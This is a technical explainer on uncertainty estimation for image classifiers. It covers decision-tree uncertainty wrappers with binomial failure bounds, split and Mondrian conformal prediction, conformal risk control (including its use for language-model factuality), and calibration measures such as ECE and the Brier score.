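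Engineers can wrap a black-box network, such as one bought from a supplier, because they need its outputs on labelled images but not its weights or logits. They cannot reuse the failure counts for another network. If the supplier retrains the network, they have to run the calibration set through it again, because the failure rate in every leaf may have changed.

A basic wrapper also does not use the network's confidence score. Two images from the same dry morning receive the same estimate even if their scores are 0.99 and 0.40. Engineers can add information from the network as a further factor. *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* recommends using the class the network predicts, since a network may be more reliable for some classes than others.

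Lange and Raulf (2026) write in *Revisiting Neural Activation Coverage for Uncertainty Estimation* that researchers have explored few wrapper-like methods for networks that are already trained. Their method also leaves the trained network unchanged, but it uses the activity of the network's internal units, so it does not work with a black box.

### Choosing the factors and collecting the data

To build an uncertainty wrapper, engineers must first define the failure mode and the scope themselves, and then list the conditions that might cause errors. Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, did this for a network that recognises German traffic signs. They defined the failure mode as naming the wrong sign, and the scope as a roadworthy passenger car driving in Germany in all kinds of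 weather. They chose nine quality factors: rain, darkness, haze, natural backlight, artificial backlight, dirt on the sign, dirt on the lens, a steamed-up lens and motion blur.

Each factor must also be measurable while the car is driving. For rain, Gerber and colleagues suggest either a rain sensor or a second neural network that detects rain in the camera image. The network avoids the need for a rain sensor but adds another component that can be wrong.

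The photographs in the German benchmark don't include weather records, so Groß and colleagues added the nine defects artificially. For training, they applied each defect at low, medium and high intensity, which gave about 409,000 images. For calibration and testing, they drew at random from 2.7 million realistic combinations of conditions generated from historical weather data and a map of German streets.

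Groß and colleagues treated the training and calibration sets differently because the two need different mixes of conditions. To learn how a steamed-up lens affects the results, the tree needs enough images showing that defect, and Kläs had warned that such images are rare in a representative sample. In the calibration set, each condition has to occur as often as the car will meet it, or the bounds will apply to the wrong mix of conditions. Artificial defects solve the problem of rare conditions, but the bounds then apply to edited photographs. Groß and colleagues consider their edits realistic enough for the results to carry over to natural images, but they did not test this.

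Engineers then run the network on every image and record whether it was right. The remaining steps use a table with one row per image, which lists the value of each quality factor and whether the network failed.

### Growing the tree

A decision tree divides these rows step by step. Groß and colleagues used CART, a standard algorithm that looks for the factor and threshold that best separate failures from correct readings. It measures how mixed a group is by its Gini impurity. If a share $f$ of the images in a group are failures, then

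$$G = 2f(1-f)$$

The impurity is 0 if all images failed or none did, and it is highest when half of them failed.

Suppose the network misreads 1,000 of 10,000 training images, so that $f = 0.1$ and $G = 0.18$. It misreads 760 of the 4,000 images that show rain and 240 of the 6,000 dry ones. The impurity is 0.308 in the rainy group and 0.077 in the dry group. The average, weighted by group size, is 0.169, so the split makes the groups slightly purer on average. Splitting the images by day of the week would leave the failure rate at about 10% in each group and the average impurity at 0.18. CART therefore splits on rain, then repeats the search within each group.

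Groß and colleagues limited the tree to eight levels. It therefore has at most 256 leaves, and readers need at most eight conditions to see how an image reached its leaf. They appear to have grown the tree on images also used to train the network. A network makes fewer errors on such images, which may lead to less useful splits. The bounds still hold because engineers compute them from other images.

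### Pruning the tree and bounding each leaf

Suppose a small tree for the sign camera first separates images taken in more than 2 mm of rain per hour from the rest. It then splits the dry images into daylight and darkness, and the wet ones by whether the lens is clear or steamed up. Engineers send 1,900 calibration images down this tree. The two dry leaves receive 1,000 and 600 images, the leaf for rain with a clear lens receives 240, and the leaf for rain with a steamed-up lens receives only 60.

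A leaf with 60 images cannot support a useful bound. Even if the network read all of them correctly, the bound at 99.9% confidence would be about 11%. Groß and colleagues required at least 200 calibration images per leaf and pruned the tree until every leaf met this condition. In the small tree, pruning removes the split by lens and leaves a single leaf for rain. Engineers then count the failures in each leaf and compute the binomial bound:

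| Leaf | Calibration images | Failures | Observed failure rate | Upper bound at 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, daylight | 1,000 | 0 | 0% | 0.69% |
| Dry, dark | 600 | 18 | 3% | 5.8% |
| Rain | 300 | 36 | 12% | 19% |

A single bound for all 1,900 images would be 4.2%, six times too high for a dry morning and far too low for rain. But pruning can hide differences in risk. If 24 of the 36 failures in rain occurred among the 60 images with a steamed-up lens, the failure rate was 40% for those images and 5% for the other 240. The merged leaf gives both groups a bound of 19%. A lower minimum number of images per leaf would keep the groups separate, but their bounds would be around 60% and 11%.

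The 99.9% confidence level applies to each bound separately, as it does in the work of Groß and colleagues. Dividing the error level by three would make all three bounds hold together at 99.9%, but it would raise the bound for dry daylight from 0.69% to 0.80%.

### Why pruning leaves the bounds valid

Engineers use the calibration images twice, first to prune the tree and then to count failures. This reuse is harmless because the pruning rule depends only on how many images reach each leaf. Knowing that 600 images were dark and dry doesn't reveal how many of them the network misread. Given that count, each image still fails independently with the leaf's own failure probability, so the number of failures follows the binomial distribution and the bound holds at its stated level. This argument would fail if pruning depended on the errors, for example if a leaf were kept separate only when none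 of its images failed. That would resemble the hidden selection that makes a bound too low when someone picks the best of many bins.

Merging can slightly distort the results when a leaf's image count is close to the minimum of 200. Suppose engineers should expect 210 images in a leaf but happen to get 190. They then merge the leaf because the calibration set contains too few images of this kind, and if these are the difficult images, the merged leaf will have slightly too few failures. The steamed-up leaf didn't have this problem, because with only 60 images it would have been merged with practically any calibration set. Engineers can avoid the distortion by using a separate set of images to decide which leaves to merge. They don't have to label the signs in that set, because the rule uses only the quality factors.

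### Following one image through the tree

A car in Germany photographs a 30 speed limit sign on a dry morning, and the network returns "limit 30". The rain sensor measures 0 mm per hour, so the image goes to the dry side of the tree. The light sensor detects daylight, which leads to the first leaf, and the wrapper returns an uncertainty of 0.69%. An engineer can read the reason off the path: there was no rain, it was daylight, and the network misread none of the 1,000 calibration images taken under these conditions.

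If a shower begins before the next sign, the image goes to the rain leaf and the estimate rises to 19%, regardless of the network's confidence score. The engineer can trace this change to a single condition and question that condition, for example by asking whether 2 mm per hour is a sensible threshold.

### Adding the scope

The tree's estimate assumes that the car is still within the target application scope. To drop this assumption, divide the probability of a correct reading into two parts:

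$$P(\text{correct}) = P(\text{correct} \mid \text{inside})\,P(\text{inside}) + P(\text{correct} \mid \text{outside})\,P(\text{outside})$$

Nobody can collect a representative sample of everything outside the scope, which would have to include foreign signs, future signs and photographs of trees. *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models* therefore makes a worst-case assumption: outside the scope, the network is never right. The second term is then zero. Write $u_{\text{quality}}$ for the probability of failure inside the scope and $u_{\text{scope}}$ for the probability of being outside it. The total uncertainty is at most

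$$u = 1 - (1 - u_{\text{quality}})(1 - u_{\text{scope}})$$

For the dry morning, $u_{\text{quality}}$ is 0.69%. If the probability of being outside the scope is at most 1%, the total is

$$1 - 0.9931 \times 0.99 = 0.0168$$

or about 1.7%. The multiplication does not require the two kinds of failure to be independent, because it uses only the definition of conditional probability. If both inputs are bounds at 99.9% confidence, the total holds with at least 99.8%, since the two error levels add up.

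The scope term dominates this result. Ten times as many error-free calibration images would lower the first bound to 0.07%, but the total would still be almost 1.1%. How the 1% is estimated therefore matters a great deal, and the figure is harder to justify than a counted failure rate. Groß and colleagues describe two ways of estimating scope compliance. Engineers can check fixed boundaries, such as the borders of Germany, or measure how similar the current data are to the development data. *Scope Compliance Uncertainty Estimate* (2023) does the latter using a statistical distance between training and operating data, but such a distance is not itself a probability. Groß and colleagues left out the scope calculation in their own study because all their images came from within the scope. *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* also left it out.

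The worst-case assumption is safe but can be too cautious. A stop sign just across the Austrian border looks much like a German one, and the network would probably recognise it, but the wrapper still assigns an uncertainty of 100%.

### When a factor is missing or badly measured

Most of the effort in building a wrapper goes into the list of factors. Kläs notes that existing data quality standards such as ISO/IEC 25012 are of little help because they are written from the perspective of a human decision maker and focus on structured data, so they lack measures for images. The list for traffic signs is also of little use in other fields. For a wrapper around networks that classify blood cells, Jöckel, Kläs and their co-authors had to invent new factors, and one kind, based on percentile ranks, made the estimates for one cell type clearly worse.

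If engineers omit an important factor, a leaf's average can be valid but hide difficult images, as happened with the bin that mixed clear weather and fog. Suppose stickers cover the symbol on 2% of signs, and the network misreads half of these but reads all other signs correctly in dry daylight. The first leaf would then contain about 10 failures in 1,000 images, and a sign with a sticker would receive the leaf's bound of 2.4%. The wrapper's output would not reveal the problem, because the tree does not include stickers as a factor.

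Even nine well-chosen factors may explain little about when a network errs. In the study by Groß and colleagues, the differences between the leaves of the basic wrapper accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in whether the network was right. No method could account for all of it, since some errors look random however they are analysed, but much of the rest could come from causes outside the nine factors.

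The guarantee still holds when a factor is measured badly, as long as the measurement is equally bad in calibration and in operation. If a rain sensor misses every fifth shower, some images taken in rain end up in the tree's leaves for dry weather. This also happens during calibration, so failures on those images count towards the bounds for these leaves. The bounds rise, and the tree separates easy images from difficult ones less sharply.

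The guarantee no longer holds if the measurement changes. If the sensor breaks and always reports 0 mm, a sign in daytime rain receives an uncertainty estimate of 0.69%, although the network misreads about 12% of such signs. The danger is particularly great when engineers calibrate with artificial rain, because they know the exact intensity of the rain they added to each photograph, whereas the car has only a sensor. To keep the guarantee, they would have to simulate the sensor's errors too, or calibrate with readings from the real sensor.

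### Sharp thresholds

A tree is easy to read because each image follows a single path, but this also makes its estimates jump. In Gerber and colleagues' example of a pedestrian detector, the uncertainty rises from 16% to 43% when the distance increases from 11.450 to 11.451 metres. Each figure is correct as an average over its leaf, but a car that brakes when uncertainty reaches 40% would react to a difference of one millimetre, much less than the error of most distance measurements.

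Gerber and colleagues tried five softer alternatives. In a fuzzy decision tree, for instance, an image near a threshold follows both branches, and the estimate is a weighted average of several leaves. In one of their examples, an image belongs with weight 0.5 to a leaf with 38% uncertainty and with weight 0.25 each to leaves with 8% and 24%:

$$0.5 \times 0.38 + 0.25 \times 0.08 + 0.25 \times 0.24 = 0.27$$

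All five alternatives smoothed the transitions but made the estimates markedly overconfident, while the plain tree showed almost no overconfidence. A weighted average of bounds is not itself a bound, because nobody has counted the failures on images with that mixture of weights. It also takes longer to read, since an engineer may have to consider every leaf instead of one.

### Extensions and standards

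As of 2026, the latest extensions of the wrapper seem to date from 2023, when Groß and colleagues adapted it to sequences of images and Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues combined it with conformal prediction. Fraunhofer IESE's *AI model with dependable uncertainty estimates* describes how the institute applied the wrapper to an existing AI component with IAV, an automotive engineering company, but gives no figures on how well the wrapper worked.

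DIN SPEC 92005, a German specification on uncertainty in machine learning, has been available since January 2024. According to Fraunhofer IESE's *DIN SPEC 92005*, it contains requirements for uncertainty estimates and uses wrappers as an example of how to meet them. Kläs was deputy chairman of the group that wrote the specification, so the example is not an independent endorsement. Fraunhofer IESE's *UncertAInty* describes a 30-month project, with funding from the German economics ministry, in which partners from industry, research and standardisation are contributing to an international specification, ISO/IEC TS 25223.

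## How does the guarantee of conformal prediction differ?

The bounds described so far leave the network's answer unchanged and attach a failure probability to it. In conformal prediction, engineers choose the failure probability first, and the method then returns a set of as many labels as are required to stay within it. The set might contain only "limit 30" for a clear photograph, but both "limit 30" and "limit 80" for a foggy one. Coverage is the probability that the set contains the true label. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes the technique as needing no assumptions about the model and very few about the data.

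### Finding the threshold

The most widely used version is split conformal prediction, which Papadopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2002. Like the binned bounds, it needs a trained network and a calibration set that was not used to train it. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) starts with a conformal score $s(x,y)$, which is high when the label $y$ fits the image $x$ badly. A simple choice is one minus the softmax value of $y$.

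Engineers compute this score for each of the $n$ calibration images, using its true label, and sort the results from smallest to largest. If $\alpha$ is the accepted probability that a set lacks the true label, the threshold $\hat{q}$ is the score in position

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. In operation, the set for a new image contains every label whose score is at or below the threshold:

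$$C(x) = \{\,y : s(x,y) \le \hat{q}\,\}$$

With 1,000 calibration images and a target of 90%, $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$ is 900.9, so the threshold is the 901st smallest score. If this score is 0.70, the set includes every label with a softmax value of at least 0.30. The sign image with softmax values of 0.947, 0.047 and 0.006 gets the set {limit 30}. A foggy image with values of 0.50, 0.38 and 0.12 gets {limit 30, limit 80}.

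### Why the sets reach their target

The only assumption in the proof is exchangeability, which means that reordering the calibration images and the new image does not change the probability of the data. Images drawn independently from the same conditions meet this assumption.

Take the 1,000 calibration scores and add the score of the new image for its true label, which nobody knows yet. Because the order is irrelevant, the new score is equally likely to be the smallest of the 1,001, the second smallest, and so on. The set contains the true label exactly when the new score does not exceed the 901st smallest calibration score, and this happens exactly when the new score is among the 901 smallest of all 1,001. The probability is therefore 901/1,001, or 90.01%. In general,

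$$P\big(Y \in C(X)\big) = \frac{\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil}{n+1} \ge 1-\alpha$$

The coverage is also at most $1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}$, provided that no two scores are equal. If some are, it can only be higher.

The proof does not assume that the network is good, so a bad network also reaches the target coverage, but with larger sets. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that if the conformal scores were random noise, each set would be a random selection of labels, just large enough to contain the true label at the target rate.

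If a network's accuracy exceeds the upper limit on coverage, the method has to return empty sets for some images. Suppose the sign camera is right on 97% of images, the engineers' target is 90%, and the upper limit is 90.1%. If every set contained at least the network's first choice, coverage would be at least 97%. To stay within the limit, the method must return an empty set for about 7% of the images. On these images, even the highest softmax value is too low for its label to be included, so an empty set can serve as a warning, but the car still has no sign to act on.

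### Coverage depends on the calibration set

The 90% coverage in the proof is an average over both calibration sets and new images. Engineers usually have only one calibration set, and once they compute the threshold from it, the coverage in operation is fixed and may be above or below 90%.

Vladimir Vovk showed that this coverage follows the Beta distribution with parameters $n+1-l$ and $l$, where $l$ is $(n+1)\alpha$ rounded down. For $n = 1{,}000$ calibration images and a 90% target ($\alpha = 0.1$), this is Beta(901, 100). Its standard deviation is about 0.95 percentage points, so coverage will typically be between 88% and 92%. Angelopoulos and Bates consider 1,000 calibration images enough for most purposes. With 100 images, the standard deviation is about 3 percentage points.

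Even with 1,000 images, about 48% of calibration sets give coverage below 90%. A 95% Clopper-Pearson bound is too low for at most 5% of calibration sets, so the standard conformal guarantee is weaker in this respect.

Engineers can remove the difference by choosing a higher threshold. If they use the 916th smallest score instead of the 901st, coverage is at least 90% for 95% of calibration sets. This leaves 84 scores above the threshold, which is also the largest number of failures in 1,000 images that keeps the one-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson bound below 10%. The two calculations agree because they use the same Beta distribution.

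The gap between the average and the bound grows when the target is strict. Using the largest of the 1,000 scores as the threshold gives sets that miss the true label in 0.1% of cases on average. At a confidence level of 99.9%, engineers can claim only that the sets miss it in at most 0.69% of cases, the same figure that 1,000 error-free images gave for a single answer. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) proposes a guarantee of this kind, about the coverage of the one predictor that engineers have. Such a guarantee is most needed when the calibration set is small, because coverage then varies most.

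### What an average over images can hide

Choosing a higher threshold does not solve a second problem, which is that coverage, like the bound for a bin, is an average over easy and difficult images. Suppose 90% of the images are clear and 10% are foggy. If the sets contain the true sign for 99% of the clear images but only 9% of the foggy ones, overall coverage is

$$0.9 \times 0.99 + 0.1 \times 0.09 = 0.90$$

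The camera meets its target overall, although its prediction sets are nearly always wrong in fog. This can easily happen with a single threshold, because foggy images tend to have the highest conformal scores and so make up most of the 10% above the threshold.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, describe the same problem in medicine, where a doctor's predicted ranges for the effect of a drug could be right for 95% of patients overall but wrong for every patient under 25. A patient would rather have conditional coverage, which requires the target to hold for each input separately:

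$$P\big(Y \in C(X) \mid X = x\big) \ge 1-\alpha \quad \text{for almost every } x$$

A better conformal score can bring coverage closer to this ideal. According to Angelopoulos and Bates, the simple softmax score gives the smallest sets on average, but it covers difficult groups too rarely and easy groups too often. Adaptive prediction sets instead use the sum of the softmax values from the highest-ranked label down to the true one. To build a set, the method adds labels in order of rank until their sum reaches the threshold. With a threshold of 0.90, the clear image above needs only "limit 30", whose softmax value is 0.947. The top two labels for the foggy image add up to only 0.88, so its set contains all three signs. The overall guarantee stays the same, and coverage in fog is usually better, but it is not guaranteed to reach 90%.

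### Why no method can guarantee coverage for every image

Vovk (2012) and Lei and Wasserman (2014) proved that no useful method can guarantee conditional coverage for every data distribution. Barber and colleagues' version of the result, for numerical predictions, is that any method with this guarantee must produce intervals of infinite average length at almost every input, except for individual inputs that have a positive probability of occurring.

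For a camera that recognizes 40 signs, the calibration set almost certainly contains no image identical to the new one. The data therefore cannot rule out that this exact image, and a tiny range of images around it, always shows a stop sign. To be valid in that case, the method must include "stop" in the set with a probability of at least 90%. The same applies to each of the other 39 signs, so the set must contain at least 36 of the 40 labels on average, even if the photograph is perfectly clear. The impossibility result for bounds on exact confidence scores holds for the same reason.

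Barber and colleagues then asked whether a weaker guarantee would be possible. They required coverage of $1-\alpha$ only for groups that make up at least a share $\gamma$ of all cases, without specifying the groups in advance. There is a crude way to achieve this. If the sets miss the true label in at most a share $\alpha\gamma$ of all cases, then even if every miss falls in a single group of size $\gamma$, the miss rate in that group is at most

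$$\frac{\alpha\gamma}{\gamma} = \alpha$$

To guarantee 90% coverage in every group that makes up a tenth of the images, engineers would need 99% coverage overall, and 99.5% to guarantee 95%. Barber and colleagues proved that no distribution-free method can do essentially better than this, so protecting every small group makes the predictions very wide. The predictions become narrower only if engineers restrict the groups they want to protect, for example to groups of similar patients.

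Researchers are still working on weaker targets. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) lists many recent attempts to go beyond average coverage, along with related impossibility results for predicting a mean or a median.

### Separate thresholds for named groups

If engineers can name the groups they care about, they can remedy this by running split conformal prediction separately in each group, a method called Mondrian conformal prediction. Suppose the 1,000 calibration images include 900 clear and 100 foggy ones. The threshold for clear images is then the 811th smallest of their 900 scores, and the threshold for foggy images is the 91st smallest of their 100. The proof applies to each group separately, so coverage in fog is now at least 90% on average over calibration sets.

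The sets in fog will be much larger than before, perhaps too large to be useful, but their size now shows how little can be determined from the camera image. The sets for clear images become smaller because their coverage falls from 99% to 90%. Engineers can keep it at 99% by choosing a different target for each group.

Small groups are still a problem because their coverage varies more. With 100 foggy calibration images, the standard deviation of the coverage is about 3 percentage points. A group also needs at least 9 calibration images for a target of 90% and at least 999 for a target of 99.9%; with fewer, the prediction set has to contain every label. The leaves of an uncertainty wrapper's decision tree could also serve as groups. Groß and colleagues required at least 200 calibration images per leaf, so coverage in the smallest leaves would have a standard deviation of about 2.1 percentage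 points.

Engineers can also form groups by the true label. If stop signs make up 1% of all signs, a camera can reach 90% coverage without ever including "stop" in a set. To prevent this, engineers compute a separate threshold for each sign from its calibration images. The true sign is not known in operation, so the camera compares the score of each candidate label with that label's own threshold. Coverage is then at least 90% among images that show a stop sign. This method does not control the probability that a sign is a stop sign when the set contains only "stop".

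Coverage may still be poor for groups that nobody specified. Engineers therefore also check for adaptivity, meaning that sets should be larger for more difficult images. The usual checks sort images into bins by difficulty and compare coverage or set size across the bins. Jang and Lee (2025), in *Quantifying and Improving Adaptivity in Conformal Prediction through Input Transformations*, warn that these comparisons can be inaccurate because some bins may contain too few images.

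### A set that contains the truth, or a bound on one answer

Conformal prediction and the uncertainty wrapper differ in what engineers choose and what they get in return:

| | Uncertainty wrapper | Split conformal prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Output for one image | One sign and an upper bound on its failure probability | A set of signs |
| What engineers choose | Confidence level | Coverage |
| What varies between images | The failure bound | The number of signs in the set |
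| What the stated probability covers | Repeated draws of the calibration set | Repeated draws of the calibration set and the new image |

A conformal set can be more useful when one action suits every sign in the set. If the set is {limit 30, limit 80}, the car can drive at 30 and obey the limit in either case. A wrapper that returned "limit 80" with an uncertainty of 19% would not indicate which other sign might be there. However, a set of twenty signs gives the car little to act on, whereas a high failure bound is still easy to compare with a threshold.

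Even when the promised coverage is 90%, sets with a single label can be wrong more than 10% of the time. Suppose half of 1,000 images get a set with one label, and 425 of these 500 labels are correct. The other 500 images get larger sets, and 475 of those sets contain the true sign. Coverage is then 900 out of 1,000, the promised 90%, but 15% of the single labels are wrong.

The guarantee holds for a target coverage chosen before seeing the image. It therefore does not apply to an uncertainty estimate that engineers obtain by raising the target for each image until a second label enters the set, such as 3% if this happens at 97%. To bound the failure rate of single labels, engineers can count the errors among the calibration images that receive single-label sets and compute a Clopper-Pearson bound, provided they set the threshold on separate images. This is the binned bound again, with images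 grouped by set size instead of confidence score.

Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction and Uncertainty Wrapper*, benchmarked the two methods alongside an uncertainty estimate from inside the network and a new combination of wrapper and conformal prediction. The wrapper gave the most reliable uncertainty estimates for single answers, while the combination gave the prediction sets with the best adaptivity and conditional coverage. The paper's abstract gives no figures for the size of these advantages.

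The first result is unsurprising, since Jöckel and colleagues note that conformal prediction was never meant for single answers. The second is more informative because it suggests that readable conditions such as rain and darkness also help form better sets, as one would expect if such conditions separate difficult images from easy ones. All four researchers work at Fraunhofer IESE, where the wrapper originated, so a comparison by another group would be stronger evidence.

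### High coverage and large sets

A target of 90% is convenient for explaining the method but far too low for a car that brakes at stop signs. A higher target requires more calibration images, at least 9,999 for 99.99% coverage. It also makes the prediction sets larger, because they must contain the true sign for images on which the network is badly wrong.

Seferis, Burton and Cheng (2023), in *Can Conformal Prediction Obtain Meaningful Safety Guarantees for ML Models?*, tested whether conformal prediction could support the strong guarantees that safety-critical uses require. They found that it could not on ImageNet, even with the best networks available at the time. They link this failure to top-$k$ accuracy, the share of images for which the true label is among the network's $k$ highest-ranked labels. With the simple softmax score, a set of five labels always contains the five highest-ranked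 ones, so if a network's top-5 accuracy is 98%, sets of at most five labels cannot exceed 98% coverage. Reaching 99.9% requires some larger sets, which conformal prediction cannot shrink without a better network or score.

This objection is strongest for tasks with a thousand classes. There are fewer classes of traffic sign, and they are easier to tell apart, so sets with high coverage might stay small in good conditions. The result still shows that the guarantee alone is a poor measure of usefulness, since a set containing every label has 100% coverage.

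The same trade-off affects numerical predictions, such as the distance to a sign. Engineers can use the absolute error as the conformal score. If the 901st smallest error on 1,000 calibration images is 1.2 metres, the method returns the network's estimate plus or minus 1.2 metres, whether the sign is near or far.

Other methods offer shorter intervals but need stronger assumptions. Sun and Liang (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large-Scale Deep Networks via Post-StoNet Modeling*, feed the output of a network's last hidden layer into a second network that contains random noise, and derive the intervals from the second network. In their experiments, these intervals were shorter than conformal ones and still contained the true value as often as required. But their theory assumes that the data come from a sparse network of this kind with known noise levels, and it requires a sufficiently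 large sample. Conformal coverage holds for any network and any number of calibration images, so it is easier to defend when nobody can check such assumptions.

### From missing labels to other kinds of error

A street scene may contain several signs at once, and then the question is what share of them the camera misses. Conformal risk control extends the guarantee to errors of this kind. Engineers need a setting $\lambda$ that makes the output more cautious as it increases, for example by including labels with lower scores. They also need a loss $\ell$, a number of at most $B$ that measures how bad an output is and never rises when $\lambda$ does. The share of missed signs meets both conditions, with $B=1$. If $\hat{R}(\lambda)$ is the average loss on $n$ calibration images, engineers choose

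$$\hat{\lambda} = \inf\left\{\lambda : \hat{R}(\lambda) \le \alpha - \frac{B-\alpha}{n}\right\},$$

which is the least cautious setting that meets the condition. The expected loss on a new image is then at most $\alpha$. For $\alpha = 10\%$ and 1,000 images, the average calibration loss must not exceed 9.91%.

The small deduction comes from the new image, whose loss nobody knows. In the worst case, its loss is $B$. The condition ensures that the average over all $n+1$ images stays at or below $\alpha$ even then:

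$$\frac{n\hat{R}(\lambda) + B}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

If engineers also knew the new image's loss, they could pick the least cautious setting for which the average loss over all $n+1$ images is at most $\alpha$. By exchangeability, that setting's expected loss on the new image would be at most $\alpha$. The setting $\hat{\lambda}$ is at least as cautious, so its loss can't be higher. If the loss is 1 when a set lacks the true label and 0 otherwise, the rule allows 99 misses in 1,000 images, which is the number of scores above the 901st.

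Angelopoulos and Bates apply this to photographs containing several objects, and to images of the gut in which a network marks the pixels that belong to a growth. They choose the threshold so that the network misses at most 10% of the objects or pixels on average. The network could meet this target by marking nine growths completely and missing the tenth, which would be worse for that patient than missing a few pixels at the edge of the growth.

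A guarantee is harder to give for a detector, which has to find the signs in a scene before naming them. It proposes boxes and gives each a score, and engineers can lower the score threshold until it misses few enough signs. But if the detector never proposes a box for a distant sign, no threshold will recover it. If signs without a box make up 12% of the total, engineers cannot get the miss rate down to 10%. Marking pixels is easier because the network scores every pixel, so a low enough threshold includes them all.

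*Model-Agnostic Uncertainty-Aware Semantic Segmentation with Conformal Risk Guarantees for Scene Understanding* argues that users who deploy such networks need guarantees that connect uncertainty to error probabilities, not just accurate uncertainty scores. It also notes that most studies of uncertainty in image segmentation focus on particular network designs or applications. It is therefore still unclear how well the estimates carry over to other networks or datasets.

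### Errors that can rise and fall

Some losses can either rise or fall as the prediction set grows. For example, the share of wrong labels in a set falls when the method adds a correct label and rises when it adds a wrong one. For such losses, Angelopoulos and Bates describe Learn then Test. Engineers test each candidate setting $\lambda$ and accept it only if the calibration data show, at error level $\delta$, that its true risk is no higher than $\alpha$.

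With many settings to test, engineers could divide $\delta$ among them, as with the bins, but they don't need to if they can guess in advance which settings are safest. They test the settings in that order, each at the full error level $\delta$, and stop at the first one that fails. They can accept an unsafe setting only if the first unsafe one in the sequence passes its test, which happens with probability at most $\delta$. This holds even if the risk doesn't rise or fall steadily. Engineers could use this method to close the gap in the cascade of Park and colleagues, by starting from the highest threshold for the quick classifier and lowering it until the bound on the added error exceeds 2 percentage points.

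The true risk exceeds $\alpha$ for at most a fraction $\delta$ of calibration sets, so the guarantee has a confidence level. In this respect it is closer to a Clopper-Pearson bound than to ordinary conformal prediction.

### Answers from language models

A language model can write any text, so listing every possible answer is impractical. Conformal factuality instead removes doubtful parts from the answer. A program splits the answer into separate claims and gives each a score, such as how often the model repeats the claim when asked the same question again. It then deletes every claim that scores below a threshold.

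Engineers set this threshold with conformal risk control. They collect answers to a set of calibration questions, have people check each claim, and give an answer a loss of 1 if any false claim remains after the deletions. Raising the threshold can only remove claims, so the loss never rises. With 1,000 questions and $\alpha = 10\%$, they choose the lowest threshold at which no more than 99 answers still contain a false claim. The probability that the answer to a new question contains a false claim is then at most 10%. To limit the share of false claims instead, they would need Learn then Test, because deleting a true claim increases that share.

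The guarantee does not limit how much of an answer the threshold removes. Suppose a quarter of all claims are false and the scores are no better than random. Even an answer cut down to a single claim would be false a quarter of the time, so the program would have to delete at least 60% of answers entirely to keep the overall rate of false answers below 10%. As with labels, the guarantee holds for any score, but the score must separate true claims from false ones to leave useful answers.

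The 10% is also an average over questions, so it could hide frequent errors about obscure people if the model is almost always right about well-known ones, just as it hid the errors on foggy images. Separate thresholds for different subjects would help, if each subject had enough checked answers. Exchangeability is arguably a bigger problem here than for a camera, because engineers can record road scenes in the places and seasons where a car will drive but have much less control over what people will ask a chatbot next month.

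## How are safeguarded estimates tested?

Engineers test uncertainty estimates by comparing them with outcomes over many test images. A single image cannot show whether an estimate of 5% was right, because the network either reads the sign correctly or misreads it. Several of the measures engineers use come from weather forecasting, where a 30% chance of rain cannot be checked against a single day either. Estimates score best on these measures when they match the observed failure rate. A safeguarded estimate is deliberately higher than that rate, so engineers have to test it differently.

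### Reliability diagrams and calibration error

A reliability diagram plots the observed failure rate against the stated uncertainty. Engineers group the test images by estimated uncertainty and draw one point per group. Calibrated estimates lie on the diagonal. Points above it show overconfidence, and points below it show underconfidence. Many papers plot accuracy against confidence instead, which puts overconfident points below the diagonal.

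The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. Suppose $N$ test images fall into $K$ groups, and group $k$ has $n_k$ images, an average stated uncertainty $u_k$ and an observed failure rate $f_k$. Then

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{N}\,|u_k - f_k|$$

Take the sign camera that attached 5% to 800 images and misread 72 of them, and attached 20% to 200 images and misread 8. The failure rates are 9% and 4%, so the error is

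$$0.8 \times |0.05 - 0.09| + 0.2 \times |0.20 - 0.04| = 0.032 + 0.032 = 0.064,$$

or 6.4 percentage points. The camera that states 8% for every image has an error of zero.

The diagram can change a lot when engineers move the boundaries between groups. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) uses isotonic regression to set the boundaries, so engineers don't have to choose them. The method merges neighbouring groups whenever the one with the higher uncertainty estimate has the lower failure rate. It would merge the sign camera's two groups into one with a failure rate of 8%, because failures were less common among the images with the higher estimate.

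### The Brier score

Glenn Brier proposed a score in 1950 that does not require groups. Let $y_i$ be 1 if the network misreads image $i$ and 0 if it reads it correctly. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the estimate and the outcome:

$$\text{bs} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (u_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better, and a perfect score of 0 requires an estimate of 100% for every misread image and 0% for every other image. In the example, each of the 72 failures in the first group adds $0.95^2$ and each of the 728 correct readings adds $0.05^2$, for a total of 66.8. The same calculation gives 12.8 for the second group. The Brier score is therefore 79.6/1,000, or 0.0796.

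The camera that always gives 8% scores better, at 0.0736, because the first camera's estimates vary in the wrong direction.

If an image has a true failure probability $p$ and the estimate is $u$, the expected squared difference is

$$(u-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The second term does not depend on the estimate, so stating $p$ itself gives the best expected score. Statisticians call scores with this property strictly proper. Calibration error is not strictly proper, because a constant estimate of 8% already achieves the best possible value.

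### What the Brier score is made of

Two cameras can have the same Brier score for different reasons. In 1973, Allan Murphy split the score into three parts, which the literature on uncertainty wrappers calls variance, resolution and unreliability. If all images in group $k$ have the same estimate $u_k$, and $\bar f$ is the overall failure rate, then

$$\text{bs} = \underbrace{\bar f(1-\bar f)}_{\text{variance}} - \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(f_k-\bar f)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(u_k-f_k)^2}_{\text{unreliability}}$$

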